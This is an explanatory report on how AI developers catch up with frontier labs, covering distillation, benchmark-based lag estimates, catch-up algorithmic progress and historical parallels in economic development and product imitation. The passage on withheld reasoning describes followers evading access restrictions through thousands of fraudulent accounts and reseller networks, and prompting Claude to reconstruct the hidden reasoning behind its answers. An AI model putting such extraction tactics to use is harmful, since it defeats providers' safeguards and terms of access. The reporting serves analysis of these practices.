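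Later developers can hire a pioneer's staff, who may bring knowledge that no paper contains. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but Epoch AI points out that many also move to the companies with the most compute, especially from universities. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. None of this evidence measures how much hiring a pioneer's staff speeds up a company, so the size of the effect is unknown.

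### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so rivals train on the text the models produce instead. DeepSeek tested how well this works by training several smaller models on 800,000 samples of output from its R1 model. The scores are percentages, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores about 25.

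| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no distillation | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

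A 32-billion-parameter model scored almost 26 points higher on the AIME when trained on R1's output (distillation) than after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distillation samples totaled only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on text samples, which a rival could also do, although Epoch AI writes that the distilled models were trained on R1's full probabilities.

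The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only 36 percent on the AIME. A follower that uses distillation can therefore score close to its teacher on an ageing benchmark while remaining far behind on harder problems.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but describes DeepSeek's share as negligible.

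Most people accept that followers distil, but they disagree about how much it matters. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy and wrote that it significantly shortens development (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

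People who train open models mostly think the agencies exaggerate. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that distillation mainly gives a model its first examples of how to reason in a new domain. These examples help with problems on which all 16 of the model's answers would otherwise be wrong. After that, the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says a developer can do without a teacher model by having its own model answer many times and retraining it on the best answers, though this takes more compute. Western companies pay human experts to write such examples, and Beren thinks Chinese companies could too, but distillation is cheaper.

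Lambert and Beren are more convincing on this point than the agencies, whose evidence is mostly about how much data companies took, not how much it improved their models. Lambert and Beren aren't neutral, since both have trained models on other models' output. But R1-Zero supports their view, because it learned to reason at close to o1's level without starting from distilled examples.

### Is copying worth a tenfold gap in compute?

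In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using theirs more efficiently. What counts is how much more the follower gains than the leader:

$$\text{remaining gap} = \text{compute gap} \times \frac{\text{leader's efficiency gain}}{\text{follower's efficiency gain}}$$

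If a new method makes both companies three times as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

Epoch AI doubts that followers invent better methods faster than leaders do, because testing ideas also takes compute. Copying the leaders' methods doesn't help followers enough either, since leaders can copy theirs too. Leaders read DeepSeek's papers, and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)).

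Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if they could learn everything they needed by copying.

That leaves distillation, which does favor the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements contributed. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the smaller model does worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

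If distillation gives a follower the equivalent of four times as much effective compute, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. Crox found that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year in recent years. At that rate, a tenfold gap equals almost a year of progress, and a 2.5-fold gap equals less than five months. So distillation could more than halve a follower's lag, but it would never put the follower ahead.

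R1 matched o1 on the AIME with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which looks like a counterexample, but Epoch AI allows for exceptions when a breakthrough is as large as reasoning models. R1 was also still 12 points behind on the broader set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran. Open models didn't close that gap until an updated R1 came out in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

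Moonshot's models are harder to explain as catching up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released. OpenAI and Anthropic were together releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so they would have released about three more by then. Passing Opus 4.5 therefore didn't put Moonshot at the frontier. But its next model, Kimi K3, scored above Claude Fable 5, then one of the best models available. The American agencies list Fable 5 among the models Moonshot distilled for K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on K3.

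This result is a serious problem for the view that a follower with much less compute can't catch up. But it rests on a handful of public benchmarks, and developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble those in such benchmarks, so it isn't decisive. Cloutier and colleagues still use Fable for their own daily work. Epoch AI had also said its own conclusion was based on limited evidence.

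### What followers have to build themselves

A follower can't copy computing power, and some methods don't work without a lot of it. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. It saw gains only after switching to models with 32 to 671 billion. Someone with the published formula but only small models could have concluded that the formula was useless.

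Reinforcement learning also needs thousands of varied tasks, each with a program that reliably checks the result and that the model can't trick. Beren considers these the real bottleneck, along with the engineering to run it all, and every company has to build them for itself. A leading company's product is hard to copy for similar reasons. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

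A student model can still surpass its teacher, though. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A follower can overtake a leader in the same way if the leader is slow to release its next model and the follower combines data from the leader's model with good training of its own, which distillation doesn't provide.

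### When pioneers hold back

The mildest way to hold back is to sell a model's answers but hide its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a test of this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that solved under 1 percent of a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3 percent, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. Reasoning added much less on the harder MATH problems, where the model reached 11 percent with answers alone and 12 to 16 percent with reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning still helped, but less than the full reasoning. The starting score of under 1 percent on such easy problems suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the right format, so some of the gain may have come from learning the format.

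Followers have found ways around these restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers provide it through networks of accounts, and one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with the models, Tom's Hardware reports, and checks on new accounts can't prevent that.

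Withholding only the very best model may do little to prevent distillation. Lambert finds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and open models now make good teachers too. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies that lack the data of companies like ByteDance or Xiaomi. Interconnects argues that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

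A pioneer that keeps a model to itself can still gain a lot by using it for research. Epoch AI expects companies that can run more of the best AI to increasingly speed up their own work, which could widen their lead even if the compute gap stays the same.

Withholding a finished model also makes followers look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. A follower that releases an equally good model eight months after GPT-4's release appears to be eight months behind, but by then OpenAI has had the capability for about fifteen months. The true lag is somewhat shorter than fifteen months, because the follower will also have had its model for a while before releasing it.

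## How large is the catch-up, and is it speeding up?

Researchers usually express the gap between two AI developers in months, counted either backward or forward. The backward-looking gap, or lag, is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level. Researchers can calculate the lag from past scores, but they have to forecast the forward-looking gap because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

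If the follower is $D$ points behind, the frontier gains $v_F$ points a year and the follower gains $v_f$, then

$$\text{lag} = \frac{D}{v_F}, \qquad \text{forward-looking gap} = \frac{D}{v_f}$$

Suppose a company is 7 points behind the frontier on the ECI and the frontier gains 14 points a year, so the company's lag is six months. If the company also gains 14 points a year, it will reach today's frontier in six months, but by then the frontier will be 7 points higher and the lag will still be six months. A constant lag therefore means the follower is improving at the same pace as the frontier.

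Followers whose lag stays constant may still benefit a lot from the leaders' discoveries. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could hardly keep pace with them if it had to discover everything itself. Its advantages as a follower offset its disadvantages but aren't large enough to close the gap.

A month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained 6 ECI points a year with non-reasoning models and now gains 14, so a seven-month lag has grown from 3.5 points to about 8. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guesses that Moonshot's July 2026 model was six months behind, less than earlier Chinese models were, but adds that each month now contains more progress.

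The two gaps can differ a lot for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates Kimi K3's ECI at 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The best American model then known, Mythos Preview, had an estimated ECI of 161, a level Chinese models would reach in March 2027 if their trend continues. The article reports a forward-looking gap of 11 months, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement in April. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, the gap is just under eight months, still well above the lag.

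### From one month to ten

Published estimates of the lag vary widely, even for the same few months. Epoch AI has used the ECI to estimate it for Chinese models and for open-weight models, two groups that now largely overlap, and lists its results on narrower tests in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index averages popular benchmarks, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

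| Follower | Measure | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | ECI | Since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
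| Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models | Hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| Open-weight models | METR time horizon | September 2026 | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
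| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Artificial Analysis scores | December 2026 | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | Artificial Analysis scores | December 2026 | 5.8 | Raschka |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, but none covered serious mathematics, long documents or cybersecurity.

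The lag of open-weight models is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that their developers train harder for the public tests. The lag also seems to grow with task length. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a Claude model almost seven months old. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

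The estimated lag also depends on how ties are counted. In its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the ECI. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples, so a model that was probably worse could still count as equal. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average difference was 8 ECI points, which the frontier gains in almost seven months at 14 points a year. Six months is therefore the better estimate, and four is close to the lowest estimate consistent with the data.

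Some of the remaining difference comes from when the lag is measured. A follower's lag drops when it releases a model, then grows by one day every day until the next release. If a company releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind at release, its lag rises from three months to nine between releases and averages six. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts only the lag on release day. Its shortest lag is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

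Some estimates measure the gap in benchmark scores rather than months. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's shortfall in benchmark performance fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. This percentage can shrink simply because the leaders are approaching the maximum score.

Together, these results put the best open-weight models roughly half a year behind in general ability. The gap is about three months on popular benchmarks and perhaps seven to ten months on tests their developers couldn't prepare for.

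### Does each generation catch up twice as fast?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choosing four benchmarks for each of the first two eras and newer agent benchmarks for the third. They measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era, and conclude that this time has halved with each era.

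In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B passed the closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT came out. In the second, the updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

But the frontier was also speeding up, which shortens the lag even if the follower is just as many points behind. The table converts the catch-up times into numbers of releases, using Cloutier and colleagues' figures for how often the leading companies released models, and into ECI points, using Epoch AI's rates of 6 and 14 points a year.

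| Era | Time to catch up | Average time between leading releases | Catch-up time in releases | Frontier's progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | About 20 months | 213 days | 2.8 | About 10 points |
| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 | About 10 points |
| Agents | 4.8–6 months | 51 days | 2.9–3.6 | 6–7 points |

Measured in releases, followers haven't sped up. Measured in ECI points, the first halving of the gap disappears, and the second becomes a reduction of about a third. The figure for the first era is rough, because the rate of 6 points a year may not fully reflect the large jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

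The 20-month gap may also be too long. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the first era's benchmarks, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so a weaker open model that Cloutier and colleagues didn't test may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. With only three eras, an error like that could account for much of the trend.

Mozilla's figures also suggest that followers are gaining. By its estimate, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If both rates held, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. The main reason for doubt is that METR estimates a faster doubling time for frontier models, 105 days or about 3.5 months. At that rate, the gap would be widening. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

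AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Its researchers warn that this narrowing doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months in October suggests the narrowing may not have lasted, though the two organisations used different tests.

The measured pace of catch-up depends heavily on where the trend starts. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind. In *How far behind are open models?*, it was smallest one month later, when R1 came out. A trend starting with V3 shows followers gaining rapidly on the leaders, but one starting with R1 shows no gain.

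There is little sign on the ECI that followers are catching up. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag of open models as roughly constant. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Chinese and American trends cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on the ECI. The fastest followers, Z.ai and Moonshot, had been improving at about the same pace as the leaders. They gained about 16 and 14 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18 without Mythos Preview). Catch-up has probably sped up on the benchmarks that followers care most about, but there is only weak evidence that it has sped up more generally.

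### How fast does the cost of matching a model fall?

Researchers can also measure catching up by how fast the compute needed to match a given capability falls, which is called catch-up algorithmic progress. A study posted on the forum LessWrong around the end of 2025 estimated that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

Its author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. The models dated from March 2023 to September 2025, and they kept only those whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely".

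For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, the author looked for models that reached at least that score with less training compute than any model before them. A straight line through these record-setters gives the rate for that level:

$$\log_{10} C_{\min}(t) = a - s\,t$$

Here $C_{\min}$ is the least compute that had been enough by time $t$ (in years), and $10^s$ is the factor by which $C_{\min}$ falls each year. If $s$ is 1, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations this year needs 10<sup>24</sup> next year.

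| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

At 65, only one model set a record, so there was no line to fit. The median of the 12 rates is 16-fold. The author's weighted average of the slopes, which gives more weight to levels with better data and none to the last three, is 57-fold.

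The 57-fold figure depends heavily on the level at 45. Without it, the same weights give about 25-fold, while the median hardly changes. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level a week later with about a tenth of that compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used far more compute than it needed to, not because algorithms had become ten times better in a week.

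As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, an 11-fold reduction, or about 46-fold a year. But Alibaba saved training compute partly by using more compute each time the model answers. The newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as much text to answer the same tests. The author estimates that running the tests cost about $38 on the newer model, compared with $3.40 on the older one.

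### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised several objections in the comments. The first was that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. Matching an inefficient model is easy, so Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

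When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the claim had been wrong, but thought this was a large change to come from removing two models, and preferred the median.

Shah's second objection was that a reliable method wouldn't give such different answers. Using only the most trustworthy compute estimates, one level showed a fall of 1.15-fold a year. When the least trustworthy estimates were included, another level showed a fall of more than 10<sup>16</sup>-fold a year. That absurd figure comes from a level with only two months of data, starting with Grok 4. Extending a sharp two-month drop to a full year raises it to about the sixth power.

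The author replied that the spread was a reason to distrust any precise figure, but that even the low end of the results was mostly above threefold, the author's previous estimate. The author's overall estimate, which had always differed from the study's headline range, was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. That interval is too wide to rule out much, although threefold is near the bottom of it.

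Shah also gave three reasons why the method exaggerates progress. Later developers are more likely to train for the benchmarks, test questions gradually leak into training data, and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. The author agreed that the first two were important limitations. The author had argued against the third that running a model usually costs little compared with what a capable attacker could afford, so the extra text reasoning models generate hardly matters for dangerous uses. Shah replied that the running cost does matter for ordinary valuable work. Shah is right, and the Qwen comparison shows how much of the saving can come from shifting costs from training to use.

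By the end, their views were close. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and said the cost of reaching a benchmark score could reasonably be estimated to fall at rates of about 16- to 26-fold, though these were perhaps slightly high.

### Why threefold and sixteenfold can both be right

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' older estimate of about threefold a year covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from training models to reason. It also averages over many models, while the LessWrong study tracks only the most efficient one at each level.

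The LessWrong study is about how few resources it takes to repeat what a pioneer has already done. A follower may do this by distilling the pioneer's model, copying its methods or skipping its failed experiments, and all of these count as catch-up progress. Forecasters of the frontier instead need to know how much further better methods will take a leader at a given level of compute, when there is no stronger model to distil and no one else's results to copy.

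Frontier algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because a direct test would mean training a model at today's scale with yesterday's methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates it indirectly with the formula

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. The constant $k$ sets how much capability extra compute buys. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with time horizons, gives $k = 0.168$. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about sixfold a year.

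With compute held constant, better algorithms would therefore have added about 0.3 capability units a year, a little over half of the frontier's total gain of 0.55. This estimate is very uncertain, since results from the three Llama families range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to ninefold. A method much like the LessWrong study's, used in an appendix to the paper, gave a median of about tenfold, but the paper's authors considered that method unreliable.

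Confusing the two rates can make a forecast wrong by years. The earlier compute example started in 2020 and had to cover 11.5 powers of ten. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and threefold annual algorithmic progress, it reached the target in 2031. Replacing threefold with 16-fold moves the date to 2026, but only by crediting the leaders with savings that are possible only after someone else has gone first.

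The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting lags. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both increase theirs 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of $a$ each year, the follower can match the leader's current model after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(3.6\,a)} \text{ years}$$

The predicted lag is almost 12 months with $a = 3$, just under seven with $a = 16$, and about five with $a = 57$. The observed lags on the ECI are mostly four to seven months, which fits the faster rates much better. This is only a rough check, because the tenfold gap comes from a few companies' total spending, and nobody outside them knows how much went into each model.

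This example also shows that catch-up progress can be very fast while the lag stays constant. Matching a given model costs 16 times less a year later, but the follower stays seven months behind indefinitely because the leader keeps releasing better models.

### The forecasts for September 2026

To make the disagreement testable, the author and Shah each predicted the smallest amount of training compute that any model scoring at least 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would have used by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training.

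| Forecaster | Central estimate | 80% interval | Implied yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | 13-fold |

Nobody can score these predictions directly on the current index. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in September 2026 and that even Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53 on the new version, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did when the two made their forecasts.

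The ECI allows a rough substitute. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp an ECI of 144.7. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash reached 144.9 on Epoch AI's later list, though with an error range of about 141 to 151. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but the model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, like the earlier Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. If Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed about a sixth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That fraction is within both forecasters' intervals, with seven months still to go.

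However, Alibaba may well have used more text. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, Qwen 3.5 Flash would have taken about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is inside the author's interval but outside Shah's. The saving would then be about 7-fold a year, compared with about 75-fold under the first assumption. Both are faster than threefold, but the estimate varies tenfold depending on how much text was used to train a single model, which is unknown. A proper test would require running the old benchmarks on the small models available in September 2026 and finding out how much compute their developers had used.

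## Have followers moved faster in the history of technology?

AI developers have been catching up with one another for only a few years, while countries have been doing so since the eighteenth century. Economists therefore have a much longer record of followers to study, including many that never caught up.

### Countries that industrialised late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a backward country often industrialises differently because it is backward, and that one difference is speed. He thought Karl Marx was only half right that an industrial country shows a less developed one a picture of its own future.

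A country that industrialises late can borrow advanced technology instead of inventing it. It can also find substitutes for things it lacks that the pioneer had, as Fishlow (2003) explains in a review of Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. England industrialised largely through free markets. German industry was short of capital and got it from large banks, while in Russia, which was further behind, the state had to step in directly. Gerschenkron expected industry in such latecomers to grow in a sudden spurt, proportionally faster than the pioneer's had.

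He also showed that a follower's growth can look faster than it is. Soviet machinery output rose quickly between 1927 and 1937, but an index that valued it at 1926–27 prices greatly exaggerated the rise. Machines that had been rare and expensive became common, and the index still counted each one at its old, high price.

Parente and Prescott (2004), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, measured how long 56 countries took to go from 10 to 20 percent of 1985 American income per person, or from about $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 dollars. The median was 45 years for countries that reached the lower level before 1950 and 15 years for those that reached it later, equivalent to growth of about 1.6 and 4.7 percent a year. The pattern is similar when the starting point is 5 or 20 percent of American income. The leading country, by contrast, has always taken at least 80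 years to quadruple its income.

The sample makes latecomers look faster than they were, because it includes only countries that had reached the 10 percent level by 1965 and stayed above it. A country can also double its income quickly without catching up. England took nearly a century to double its income after 1750, but since 1900 the leaders have doubled theirs about every 35 years. A country that doubles its income in 40 years today is growing much faster than England did but still falling further behind the leaders.

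Parente and Prescott think a country needs more than a late start to catch up with the leader. In their model, a country that begins modern growth in 1700 multiplies its income by 1.2 in 50 years, and one that begins in 1900 doubles it, because the world's useful knowledge is growing faster by then. But the later country keeps falling further behind the leader for about a century after it starts. It catches up only if it becomes more efficient, which they attribute to removing rules that keep businesses from using better technology and working practices.

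To test this on Japan, they raise the country's efficiency to the American level in 1957 and check whether the model reproduces what happened next. It does, but only if businesses and workers were also investing 35 to 55 percent of GDP in things that national accounts leave out, such as training. That is a lot of unmeasured investment, so the test is better evidence that their explanation is possible than that it is right.

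### Where Japan stopped

Japan's income per person rose from 25 percent of the American level in 1957 to 50 percent in 1969. American income per person grew 40 percent over the same 12 years, so Japan's grew 2.8-fold, or about 9 percent a year. Someone who extrapolated Japan's relative gains would have expected it to reach the American level in 1981 and double it by 1993.

A better rule for followers is that they close a constant fraction of the remaining gap each year. If $G$ is the logarithm of the leader's income divided by the follower's, then

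$$G(t) = G_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the start and $h$ is the time it takes to halve. Going from a quarter of the leader's income to half of it halves this gap, so for Japan $h$ is 12 years. The rule then predicts 82 percent of American income in 1991 and 89 percent in 2000. According to Costa, Kehoe and Raveendranathan (2016), in *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited, Part 2*, who use a slightly different measure of income, Japan reached 80 percent in 1991 and then settled at about 77.

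So the slowdown up to 1991 is about what one would expect of a follower with less and less left to copy. The stop afterwards needs another explanation, because Japan still had plenty to borrow. It had become the world leader in making cars, but was well behind American practice in retailing, food processing, house-building and health care. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that the cause was institutions that protected inefficient ways of working, but a decade of recession makes this hard to test.

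A follower can overtake a leader. The United States overtook Britain in 1901 after growing faster for about 30 years. No major economy has repeated this in recent decades. Japan, which many people had predicted would pass the United States, came closest, reaching 80 percent of the US level.

Most countries never got nearly that far. In 1960 more than half the world's population lived in countries that had never had 25 years of steady growth, and by 2010 less than 2 percent did. But the share living in countries that had ever reached 35 percent of American income fell slightly over the same period, from almost 21 percent to 19. Latin America stayed at roughly a quarter of the leader's income for a century, and Africa fell further behind between 1960 and 2000. Growth had become easy to start, but catching up was as rare as before. Gerschenkron's theory explains little of this, as Fishlow points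 out, because Gerschenkron built it around the successes. He studied Austria as a failure, but it was never central to the theory.

### What it costs to copy a product

Companies follow one another much faster than countries do, and economists can compare a follower's costs with the pioneer's directly. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner first did this in 1981, with 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they counted everything a company spends to develop a product and bring it to market, including factories and the start of marketing. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on the innovator's estimates.

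On average, an imitator spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long. But for half the products, the imitator spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with similar products. Patents don't reveal such know-how, and a rival may need years to acquire it.

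An imitator that takes 30 percent less time than a pioneer to develop each product still won't get ahead if it has to wait for something to copy. Suppose the pioneer takes five years per product and starts the next as soon as one goes on sale. The imitator starts copying each product at its launch and finishes three and a half years later, so its lag stays the same.

Patents slowed imitators less than one might expect. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 percent, but by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, which are often easy to analyse and reproduce. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have revealed the company's secrets.

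Pioneers still usually made a good profit, even though much of the benefit went to customers and other companies. In a separate study of 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and colleagues found a median return of 25 percent a year for the innovating company and 56 percent for society. Two later studies covered 20 innovations each. One found returns of 36 percent for the company and 70 percent for society, and the other found 24 and 99 percent. Some pioneers also had a well-known brand, which kept out rivals who could have copied the product cheaply. These returns don't show that the pioneers stayed in the lead.

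### Using a technology and being able to build it

Countries now adopt new technologies much sooner after their invention than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption.

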